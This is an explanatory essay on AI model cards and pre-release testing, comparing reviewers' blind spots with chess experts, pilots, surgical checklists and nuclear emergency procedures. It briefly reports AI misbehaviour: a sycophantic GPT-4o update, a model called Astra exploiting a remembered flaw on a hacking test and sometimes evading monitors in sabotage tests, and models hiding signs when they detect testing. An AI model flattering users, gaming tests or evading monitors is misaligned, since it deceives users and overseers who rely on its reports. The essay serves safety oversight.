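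Developers often add a topic to their model cards after it has caused problems. For example, the GPT-5 documentation that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed includes tests for sycophancy, which OpenAI added to its launch process after releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A chapter's length is also a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills, which have the shortest chapter in the table, although the company published a separate technical article about them.

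Much of a model card stays the same from one model to the next. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, has 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the cards for the three preceding models as very similar and skips what had barely changed. A later review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, again focuses on the changes in a card of more than 200 pages.

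Repetition across model cards makes models easier to compare, but it can also make a new finding easy to miss. It would help to open each card with a short list of findings that have no counterpart in earlier cards. Anthropic already puts a changelog at the front, but it covers changes made to the document since publication, and the June entries include corrected figures and standardised spelling.

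### The "Impressions" chapter

The Mythos Preview card was Anthropic's first to include a chapter called "Impressions". The company explained that regular users recognise each model's character, but formal evaluations often miss its subtler aspects. Staff who had used the model for several weeks contributed outputs they found striking, revealing or amusing. The chapter describes how the model behaves in chat and in software work, what happens when it talks to itself, and how it responds to a user who keeps typing only "hi".

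Anthropic also gave the model access to staff discussions about it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and asked it to describe its own habits. *Section 7*, an outside summary of the chapter, describes the observations as illustrations rather than evidence, but says they matter more than usual because the public could not try the model.

A chapter like this gives testers somewhere to record a vague concern. The people who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off had no failed test to report, but they could have contributed a few odd conversations. Other staff could then have looked for the same pattern and designed a test for it.

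The chapter has weaknesses as evidence, though. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, and readers don't know what it left out or how often the behaviour occurred. Anecdotes are also easy to mix up. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the chapter because it had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could judge an observation more easily if the card recorded who made it, how many conversations they had seen and whether anyone investigated further.

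### Late and missing cards

Even a good model card is little use to people who need the information before the card is published. Some developers don't publish one at all. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without one. Few developers have firmly promised to publish test results. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their commitments to share evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest. Google DeepMind scored 43% and had not committed to making its results public.

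Anthropic may have published its analysis of Mythos Preview too late. The company published the system card and a separate analysis of alignment risks on April 7, 2026, 42 days after it began using the model internally. By then, some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic probably broke its own rule requiring a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy does not define public deployment, but the post argues that giving the model to the first partners should count, since Anthropic seems to have counted the limited release in April.

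The author is less sure whether Anthropic also broke its 30-day rule for risky internal models. The 30 days begin when the company determines that a model falls under the rule, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. The author guesses that Anthropic would say it had complied with this rule, but doesn't know how it would defend the early release to partners.

The author considers these details minor in themselves but worries about a company that can't reliably follow its own checklist. Clearer wording would fix part of the problem. If the 30 days began on the first day of internal use, outsiders could check the dates without knowing what Anthropic had decided or when.

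### What does an empty box mean?

A standard form sets a minimum for what developers report and makes omissions easy to see. If a card has nothing under its child safety heading, any reader can ask why, but can't tell whether the developer looked for problems and found none or never looked.

The difference can be large. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a certain problem, and *d* the chance that a search would find it. If the developer searches and finds nothing, the chance that the problem is there falls to:

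*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that the chance of a problem (*p*) is 20% and the chance that a search would find it (*d*) is 90%. The chance of a problem is about 2% after an unsuccessful search and still 20% without a search. Now suppose that half of developers search, and that developers leave the box blank if they find nothing or never search. A reader who sees a blank box should put the chance of a problem at about 12%, which is far too high for developers who searched and too low for those who didn't.

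A form could separate these cases by making authors choose one of several entries for each heading:

| Entry | What the author must add |
|---|---|
| Not considered | Nothing, since this is the default |
| Considered but not tested | The reason, such as a lack of suitable data |
| Tested, nothing found | The methods, the time spent, the testers' expertise and what they could have missed |
| Problem found | The evidence and what the developer did about it |
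| Withheld | The reason, and who outside the company has seen the details |

The smile detector's card already comes close to using the second entry for race. Under a general heading such as "unexpected behaviour", an author might write that three experienced testers used the model freely for 20 hours each and noticed nothing unusual. Nobody can calculate *d* for a problem that no one has imagined, but this entry is much more informative than a blank. Readers could see if another developer spent only an hour or asked only biology specialists.

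Authors could still exaggerate how hard they had looked, or choose "tested, nothing found" after a token effort. So someone outside the team that built the model would need to be able to talk to the testers and check their notes.

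## How do experts cope with problems they have not met before?

A statement that three experienced testers found nothing unusual in a model is reassuring only if experience helps people notice unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have studied this in chess players, airline pilots and students. Experience usually helps, but it can also draw attention to the familiar parts of a problem and away from the new part.

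### Routine and adaptive experts

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out known procedures quickly, accurately and almost automatically. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the problem changes.

Hatano and Inagaki called this understanding conceptual knowledge. A person who has it can explain why a procedure works, or at least tell whether an unfamiliar variation would work and adjust the procedure to new conditions. Without it, someone whose usual method fails can only make small changes by trial and error.

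Hatano and Inagaki illustrated the difference with two hypothetical examples. An amateur gardener might grow African violets for years in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity without learning what conditions the flowers need. A farmer who works outdoors sees how crops respond as the weather changes from year to year, and can probably cope better with an unusual season or a plant disease. Hatano and Inagaki did not test any gardeners or farmers.

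Routine expertise can be extraordinary but narrow. Hatano studied abacus masters who calculated by picturing an abacus. After thousands of hours of practice, they could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit, a very similar task, was ordinary, at about seven items.

In AI testing, a routine expert can run a hacking benchmark correctly and record the score. An adaptive expert also knows what ability the score is meant to measure, and is more likely to notice when a model has scored well without using it. For example, someone who looked only at the score could have missed that Astra once used a flaw it remembered instead of the one it was given.

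### What makes an expert adaptive?

Hatano and Inagaki suggested three influences on which kind of expert a person becomes. They called their ideas tentative and the evidence scanty.

The first is variation in the task. Home cooks have to adjust when an ingredient is missing or a pan is the wrong size, and so learn what each step of a recipe is for. People who follow precise instructions with standard equipment have less chance to learn this. Hatano and Inagaki worried that modern technology removes such variation and so makes understanding harder to acquire.

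People also need to be free to experiment. When a result matters a lot, the conventional method is usually the safest choice, so people try fewer alternatives. In one of Hatano and Inagaki's experiments, college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Those who expected an evaluation spent longer on it and looked up more words, but they did less to spell out what the letter left readers to infer.

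The third influence is whether colleagues and teachers value understanding. If they do, people often have to explain why a method is appropriate, and they can try new versions of it even if this slows them down. Asking for such explanations looks like a waste of time in a group that values quick results.

A release review has some of the conditions that produce routine experts. Standard benchmarks give every model the same tasks, which makes scores comparable but removes much of the variation from testers' work. The stakes are high and there is often a launch date, so testers have good reason to stay with accepted methods. Developers could give testers time to experiment between reviews, when a failed idea would not delay a product. How much testers' colleagues value understanding over speed probably differs between companies, and outsiders can't easily tell.

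### How to test whether people are ready to learn

Most exams measure what people can do without help. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, call this "sequestered problem solving", because the person has no access to new information and no chance to try an idea and revise it. They argue that such exams miss an important ability, preparation for future learning, which is how well someone can learn to solve an unfamiliar problem when information is available.

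In a simple demonstration, Kay Burgess asked ten-year-olds and college students to plan the recovery of bald eagles in their state. Both groups produced unworkable plans, so they would have looked equally ignorant on an ordinary exam. Burgess then asked what they would like to know. The children asked what eagles eat and how big they are. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem eagles need and what had caused their decline. Burgess did not have time to check whether the better questions led to better plans.

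School principals later worked on the same problem. Most of their plans were also unworkable, and some drew on schemes for moving wolves or bears. But the principals treated these comparisons as guesses and began looking for information. Schwartz and colleagues consider this caution a strength, since people who are confident in a wrong analogy have no reason to learn more.

A more rigorous test involved 15 classes of ninth-grade students, who are about 14 or 15. The problem was to compare scores from different distributions, such as a record in the high jump and a record in the javelin. The experiment had three stages:

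1. For about 30 minutes, some students tried to invent a method of comparison, while others learned a method from a teacher and practised it.
2. In a later test, half of each group received a worked example showing how to calculate standardised scores.
3. Near the end of the same test, everyone met a new problem that required standardised scores.

None of the students who tried to invent a general method in the first stage succeeded. But those who then received the worked example solved the final problem about twice as often as any of the other three groups. Without the example, they did poorly. Students who had learned the method from a teacher did equally well with or without the example. Trying to invent a method had apparently prepared students to understand the example, a benefit that appeared only when the test included one.

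Another comparison in the same work is less convincing. After a few hours of similar lessons, 34% of high school students found a way, without being taught one, to measure how two quantities vary together. Only 12% of students at a leading university did so after a semester of statistics. The two groups differed in many other ways, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap.

*Preparing Medical Students for Future Learning Using Basic Science Instruction* (Mylopoulos and Woods, 2014) reported that learning the science behind diseases helped students learn related material later, although an ordinary test of diagnosis had not shown this benefit.

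Schwartz and colleagues treat efficiency and innovation as separate dimensions, so a person can be good at both. They do not recommend teaching innovation alone. Someone who can do the routine parts of a problem without effort has more attention left for the unfamiliar part, and general lessons in creative thinking are little use to a person who doesn't know the subject. A tester looking for a new kind of cyberattack therefore has to know the old kinds very well.

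Developers could use the same approach to choose testers. To test preparation for future learning, they could give candidates an unfamiliar model, its documentation and a few hours, then assess the questions they asked and how readily they dropped a mistaken first idea. In a conventional exam, candidates would run known evaluations instead.

### How a familiar method hides a better one

Knowing one good method can stop people from seeing another. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. In an example from Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once, then fill the smallest jug twice:

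127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins gave people five problems about measuring out a target amount with jugs, all solved by the same method. That method also worked on the next two problems, but so did a much shorter one. For instance, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, a person can calculate 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, or simply 23 − 3. More than 80% missed the shorter method. A final problem could be solved only by the short method, and 64% failed to solve it. In a comparison group that had skipped the first five problems, only 5% failed.

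Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tried a similar experiment with strong chess players, since people who have just solved five puzzles are not experts. They showed each player a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one, with no time limit. One took five moves and used smothered mate, a famous pattern that children learn early. The other took three moves and was less familiar. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second position.

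| Skill level | Number of players | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | – |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | – | 0% |

The candidate masters all had the skill to find the shorter mate, but none found it when the familiar one was also available. In that position they did no better than average club players did when the familiar mate was absent. Across the expert group, the familiar solution lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have no chance of winning a game.

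All the players, including the grandmasters, saw smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. The typical successful player found it within 10 seconds, and the typical unsuccessful one gave up after 8 or 9. The grandmasters did not succeed by trying harder, but the experiment can't show whether the others would have found the shorter mate if they had spent ten minutes looking.

Eye-tracking helps explain why a second look often fails. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, found that a chess player's first idea draws their attention to the features of the board that fit it, even when they believe they are searching for alternatives. If the same happens in a model review, a tester who sincerely reports looking for other problems may mostly have looked again at the ones they already had in mind.

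*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports that all the experts and most of the novices avoided a familiar move when it was a blunder. A familiar method is therefore most likely to mislead people when it produces an acceptable answer, because they see no reason to look for a better one. Reviewers are in this position when a model passes every test on their checklist.

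People who already know the answer also underestimate how hard it is to find. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 strong chess players and asked how many others would find the shorter one. The 12 players predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. After an accident, investigators know what the testers missed, so they may also think it was more obvious than it was.

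### What happens to pilots in unfamiliar emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, often in the same form each time. The psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this training carries over to unfamiliar circumstances. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). All 18 responded correctly when emergencies occurred as they did in training. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances they had not practised, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

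The pilots knew what to do in both cases, so they probably had trouble recognising the emergency. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise emergencies and that predictable drills leave this skill out. A developer's staff could have the same trouble when a model reaches a listed danger by a route they did not foresee. They may have a good procedure for a model that can help make a biological weapon and still not realise that their model can do so.

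Surprise may also have made the pilots perform worse. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues point out that Casner and his co-authors did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. To separate surprise from unfamiliarity, Landman's team had 20 pilots practise a stall recovery procedure and shortly afterwards gave them the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall came without warning, though the researchers had also distracted them at that moment by asking them to rate how sick they felt.

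Pilots face some pressures that people reviewing AI models do not. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* linked startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening, to slower thinking. A study for the European aviation regulator EASA warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Reviewers usually have days, and nobody's life depends on what they do in the next few seconds. But people can also be surprised when what they see slowly diverges from what they expect, and that can happen to reviewers too.

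Less predictable training seems to help. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on. The other ten faced failures in a mixed order, with changes in the wind and timing, and learned the cause only after their first attempt at each. All the pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect, a condition in which they had not been taught to land.

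| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |

During practice, the first group's pilots had generally taken longer to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance in training could therefore have chosen the wrong one, just as a conventional exam would have undervalued the statistics students' attempts at invention.

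The benefit was limited, however. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the fault or how well they understood it. Unpredictable practice had taught the pilots principles that applied to a new combination of engine and rudder failures, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general. The experiment was also small. Because the pilots took the test soon after practising, the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

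If AI testers learn in the same way, practice with many forms of deception should help them recognise a new form. It would help much less with an ability unrelated to deception. Developers would need to vary the subject of the practice as well as its details, and they still could not cover everything.

### Is adaptive expertise different from being very good?

The grandmasters avoided the trap that caught weaker experts, so the most flexible players were also the best. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a grandmaster has probably seen the less familiar pattern more often than weaker experts have and can recall it within a few seconds. If so, flexibility comes from knowing more, and a developer that wants adaptive testers should hire the people who know the most about the subject.

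However, when experimenters changed the rules of bridge, deep changes gave experts more trouble than they gave novices, though the experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a different game, at which nobody is yet an expert. That is fair for chess and bridge, but a model with an unprecedented ability may change the rules for its testers in much the same way, which would make the bridge experiment the closer comparison.

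It is easier to show that training matters than to identify an adaptive person. In the Delft experiment, researchers assigned most of the pilots to groups at random and moved a few to keep the groups similar in experience, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the groups. No comparable evidence shows that an interview or test can identify people who will be good at noticing new dangers in AI models by measuring anything other than their intelligence and knowledge of the field.

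### When can reviewers trust their intuition?

Some of the testers who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update thought it felt slightly off, and they were right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting such feelings. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly, but they agreed on both conditions. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

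AI release reviewers meet these conditions for some judgements and not for others. The assessments below are rough.

| What the reviewer is judging | Are the signs regular? | Is the feedback good? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chat model's manner has changed for the worse | Fairly, within one family of models | Yes, users often react within days |
| Whether an attack on software works | Yes | Yes, the attack succeeds or fails |
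| Whether a model is slowly changing people's beliefs | Unknown | Poor, since many other things influence beliefs |
| Whether a model could help cause a catastrophe | Unknown | Almost none |

Even in the better cases, AI models behave in only partly regular ways. Successive models from one company have much in common, so people who use them every day learn what is normal. But a new training method can change what a sign means, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may hide the signs altogether.

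Feedback is the greater problem. Chess players and pilots can practise thousands of times, while a reviewer sees only a handful of new frontier models in a year. If reviewers clear a dangerous model, the harm may appear much later, or nobody may trace it to the model. If they stop a safe one, they may never learn that it was safe. Reviewers could work for years without finding out how good their judgement is. Developers could supply some of the missing feedback by having reviewers examine models with deliberately hidden problems, but this only covers problems that someone has already thought of.

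The GPT-4o testers were judging a chat model's manner, where intuition is most likely to be right. Their success is not evidence that they would sense a new route to a biological weapon. On such questions, a tester's unease is still a reason to investigate, because an investigation can reveal a false alarm. A tester's feeling that everything is fine is much weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the model resembles earlier ones.

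### From individuals to companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people working alone. The chess players sat in a quiet room, and the pilots in the stall experiment flew by themselves, although airliners have two pilots who can correct each other. Participants in these experiments only had to find the right answer, whereas in a company the person who notices a danger must also report it, and someone with authority must act.

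Suppose a tester has a 40% chance of noticing a new danger, always reports it, and works for managers who act on a quarter of such reports. The company has a 10% chance of responding to the danger. Training that doubled the tester's chance to 80% would raise this to 20%. Without any training, the company would also reach 20% if its managers acted on half of the reports. None of the experiments on individuals helps explain what leads managers to act on more reports.

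Groups may notice more than individuals, because people with different backgrounds start from different ideas. Schwartz and colleagues retell a story about engineers who struggled to build a mechanical picker that wouldn't bruise tomatoes. When botanists joined them, the group decided to develop a tomato with a thicker skin. This story is only weak evidence, though. A team whose members all trained on the same tests might share the same first idea and feel more certain of it because everyone agrees.

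The evidence that companies can become too efficient to adapt is also thin. Schwartz and colleagues report that business executives told them Six Sigma, a programme for making production more consistent, can reduce innovation if a company applies it everywhere without thought. Hatano and Inagaki's claim about cultures that value understanding was a proposal for research. An AI developer could reasonably try both ideas, by giving testers time to explore and asking them to explain their methods, but it would have to measure the results itself.

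## Do written procedures help in emergencies nobody foresaw?

A company can also prepare for danger by writing down what its staff should do. Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether this works, because hospitals perform enough operations to compare results with and without a checklist.

### Checklists in surgery

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams stopped before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Each time, they confirmed aloud that they had done basic steps such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics and counting the sponges. The researchers compared patients treated before and after each hospital adopted the checklist.

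Thousands of hospitals adopted surgical checklists. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with those in three months afterwards.

Other checklists are for emergencies during an operation, such as a cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial, first published in 2013, in which 17 teams faced such crises in a simulated operating room. Each team handled half of the crises with checklists and half from memory, while reviewers recorded which of 47 key steps it completed.

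| Study | Size | Measure | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, 7,688 patients | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| | | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, 215,711 operations | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| | | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Gawande and colleagues | 17 teams, simulated crises | Key steps missed | 23% | 6% |

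Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but not one as large as in the eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved.

### Why did the surgical studies disagree?

Ontario's hospitals may not have used their checklists properly. They reported using them in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients whose checklists were fully completed did much better, though Urbach and colleagues think this is partly because those patients differed from the rest. For example, staff may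 skip steps when a patient is in immediate danger.

Ontario also did not require formal team training. Except for the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer set of checklists.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found similar improvements whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams still knew about the project. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant either, although complications clearly fell.

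At one of those four hospitals, teams carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The benefit must have come from something other than doing those steps more often, perhaps from making the team stop and talk, or from the attention that came with the study.

Later research has not settled the disagreement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, includes a Scottish study of more than five million hospital patients that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*,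 a review of 25 studies, includes a study across 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries.

The crisis trial has a stronger design because it randomly assigned which emergencies each team handled with checklists, and every team missed fewer steps when it had them. But it measured steps completed in a simulator, where no patient's life was at stake. Some participants picked up a checklist and put it down during the crisis. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a randomised trial in which primary care staff faced simulated emergencies in their own workplaces, and checklists made no significant difference. One problem was physical skill. Staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time, and a written reminder may not help someone who has never learned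 to use the device.

Checklists therefore seem to help people remember known steps, provided that they have the necessary skills and really use the list.

All three main studies concern hazards that the checklist writers had foreseen. Surgeons already knew about infection, blood loss and operations on the wrong part of the body. In the crisis trial, reviewers could score 47 steps only because doctors already agreed on the right response to each emergency. Nobody could write such a scoring sheet for an emergency that no one had foreseen.

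Both kinds of checklist leave some room for the unexpected. Under the WHO checklist, the surgeon goes over any "critical and unexpected steps" before the first cut, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how faithfully teams held these conversations, so nobody knows how many unforeseen problems they revealed.

The crisis set includes two checklists for patients whose diagnosis is unknown, one for dangerously low blood pressure and one for low oxygen. A team can start treating the symptom while it looks for the cause. The nuclear industry rebuilt its emergency procedures around this idea after an accident in 1979.

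### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and a reactor began to lose its cooling water. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation reached the public. According to the President's Commission that investigated, mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse.

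The plant's emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that each covered a particular kind of accident. In *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016), the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum explains that workers using such procedures had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. He adds that even with the right diagnosis, a procedure was little help if the equipment it named was broken or unavailable.

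Operators who misdiagnosed an accident could therefore follow the wrong procedure perfectly. An accident nobody had analysed might have no procedure at all. The Boeing 747 pilots had a similar problem when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form.

Regulators required plant designers to show that a reactor could withstand a list of "design basis events", accidents that engineers had judged severe and likely enough to consider. The accident at Three Mile Island was more severe than any on the list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) acknowledged that engineers might have overlooked other significant accident sequences.

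### From causes to symptoms

The United States changed its emergency procedures over several years:

1. In October 1979, the task force found that the regulator's reviews of emergency procedures were inadequate. It wanted specialists from several fields to review them, and procedures based on realistic analysis of how a plant would behave. It also recommended that each plant choose the smallest set of measurements that would reveal whether it was safe, and display them in one place.
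2. In 1980, the regulator required plants to reanalyse accidents and revise their procedures. The work covered small leaks, poor core cooling and other disturbances.
3. In December 1981, Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, proposed that operators protect a ranked set of "safety functions". They defined these as groups of actions that prevent the core from melting or limit the release of radiation.
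4. By 1982, all four companies that designed American reactors had submitted technical guidelines based on the new analyses.
5. In September 1982, the regulator published guidance on how to write the new procedures. Each plant then had to adapt its reactor designer's guidelines to its own equipment.

The resulting procedures are called symptom-based. Operators use measurements, such as the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, to decide whether a vital function is in danger. If the core is getting too hot, they get water into it with any pump that works, and try another if that one fails. They can look for the leak at the same time, but they don't need to find it first.

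One useful measurement is subcooling, the margin by which the water is below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island, the operators relied on a water level reading that was misleading because steam had formed elsewhere in the system. Under a rule based on subcooling, they would have kept the emergency water running, even without realising that a valve was open.

At many plants, operators who recognise an accident still follow the procedure for it, because this is usually the quickest way to recover. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the vital functions. If one is in serious danger, the crew switches to the procedure for restoring it, whatever accident they had diagnosed. This keeps the advantages of having procedures for known accidents and limits the damage when an accident has no procedure or the crew misdiagnoses it.

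### How well do symptom-based procedures work?

There is little direct evidence on whether written procedures help in emergencies nobody foresaw. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.C* estimated that, for one common type of reactor, better procedures of all kinds would reduce the frequency of core melts from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of reactor operation, a fall of 28%. But the commission's contractor had assumed from the start that better procedures would reduce human error by 30%, so the estimate is not evidence that the procedures succeeded. The commission used it to decide whether the work was worth an expected $456 million.

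A before-and-after comparison like those in surgery would be difficult because core melts are so rare that even a large improvement might not show up in the accident record for decades. American plants also changed their training, control rooms and staffing after 1979, which makes the effect of the procedures hard to isolate. The case for the procedures therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind their design, which avoids a specific failure that contributed to a real accident and requires less of operators under pressure.

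The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed the limits of written procedures. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators and much of its electrical equipment. Two of the reactors lost nearly all their instrument readings. Workers restored some readings by connecting car batteries to the gauges, and they tried to pump in water with fire engines, but three reactor cores melted.

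Operators can follow a symptom-based procedure without knowing the cause of an accident, but they need to be able to see the symptoms and respond to them. At Fukushima, the flood took away both abilities. Even the readings that workers recovered could be misleading. At the first reactor, a gauge showed water above the fuel when the core was already severely damaged.

American plants responded by adding portable pumps and generators, some of which they store away from the reactors. This equipment can cool a core or power its instruments after a flood, a fire or an event no one foresaw. The industry still aimed to protect functions, but had realised that the means of protecting them could all fail together.

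### Why a list of functions can be nearly complete

An accident can release a large amount of radioactive material only if it damages nuclear fuel and the material escapes the barriers around it. Engineers can work backwards from that harm to three basic functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material. If the plant maintains all three, the public is safe from a large release, whatever else has gone wrong.

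Working forwards from causes is much harder. Suppose a plant has only 20 important parts, each of which either works or fails. The number of possible combinations is

2^20 = 1,048,576

A real plant has thousands of parts, which can also fail partly, at different times or because of a mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force noted that some equipment officially classed as unimportant for safety could still affect the safety systems. Heat and moisture from a leak might switch on a device that should be off. No one can list every such combination, but each could cause a large release only by defeating at least one of the same three functions.

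But a list of functions is only as complete as people's understanding of the harm. A procedure for protecting the reactor core doesn't protect used fuel in a storage pool. Engineers can correct this sort of omission because they know where the fuel is and how it behaves.

### Does AI have vital functions?

AI developers have some protections that work in a similar way, because staff can use them without knowing in advance which danger will appear.

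| Function | Does it work against an unlisted danger? | What can defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier version | Yes, once someone decides to act | Delay, or copies that the developer doesn't control |
| Limiting who can use a model | Yes | Harm by approved users, or by the model itself |
| Keeping control of the weights | Yes | Theft, or a decision to publish them |
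| Detecting misuse | Only partly | Harm that looks like ordinary use |

OpenAI's response to GPT-4o's sycophancy is the clearest example, because the company could restore the previous version without having a test for that behavior. Anthropic's limits on who could use Claude Mythos Preview likewise did not depend on a threshold for hacking. Securing a model's weights also helps, because a developer that loses control of them can no longer withdraw the model or restrict its use.

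These protections could matter as much as better tests. In the earlier illustration, the list left out 10% of severe risk paths and the tests missed another 4.5%. Suppose the developer could stop 80% of the missed listed paths after release before they caused severe harm, but only 30% of the unlisted ones, because staff would take longer to recognise them. The share that still led to harm would be:

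4.5% × 0.2 + 10% × 0.7 = 7.9%

Without these protections, perfect tests would reduce the risk only to 10%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how even a fairly weak defence against unlisted dangers can be worth having.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Detecting misuse often depends in practice on a list of known dangers, even though it sounds like a single function. A classifier trained to recognize and block requests for help with biological weapons may miss a conversation about some new danger. Reactor operators can measure the temperature of the core without knowing why it is rising, but nobody has a comparable gauge for harm from AI in general.

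A developer can also watch for broader signs, such as sudden changes in how people use a model, complaints from users, or a model gaining access to systems it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised behaviour covers the last of these. Staff can recognise that a model has crossed a security boundary without knowing what it would have done next. But such monitoring would miss a model that slowly changed its users' beliefs through conversations that all looked normal.

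A faulty water gauge may mislead a reactor operator, but an AI model can actively evade monitoring, as Astra sometimes did with OpenAI's monitors in sabotage tests. A developer therefore needs some signs that a model can't easily influence, such as records kept on a separate system.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo its effects. After Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography, other people could study and improve it without access to the Claude model that had found it. If that attack had broken a widely used encryption standard, switching off the model would not have repaired the encryption. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all, because anyone may have a copy.

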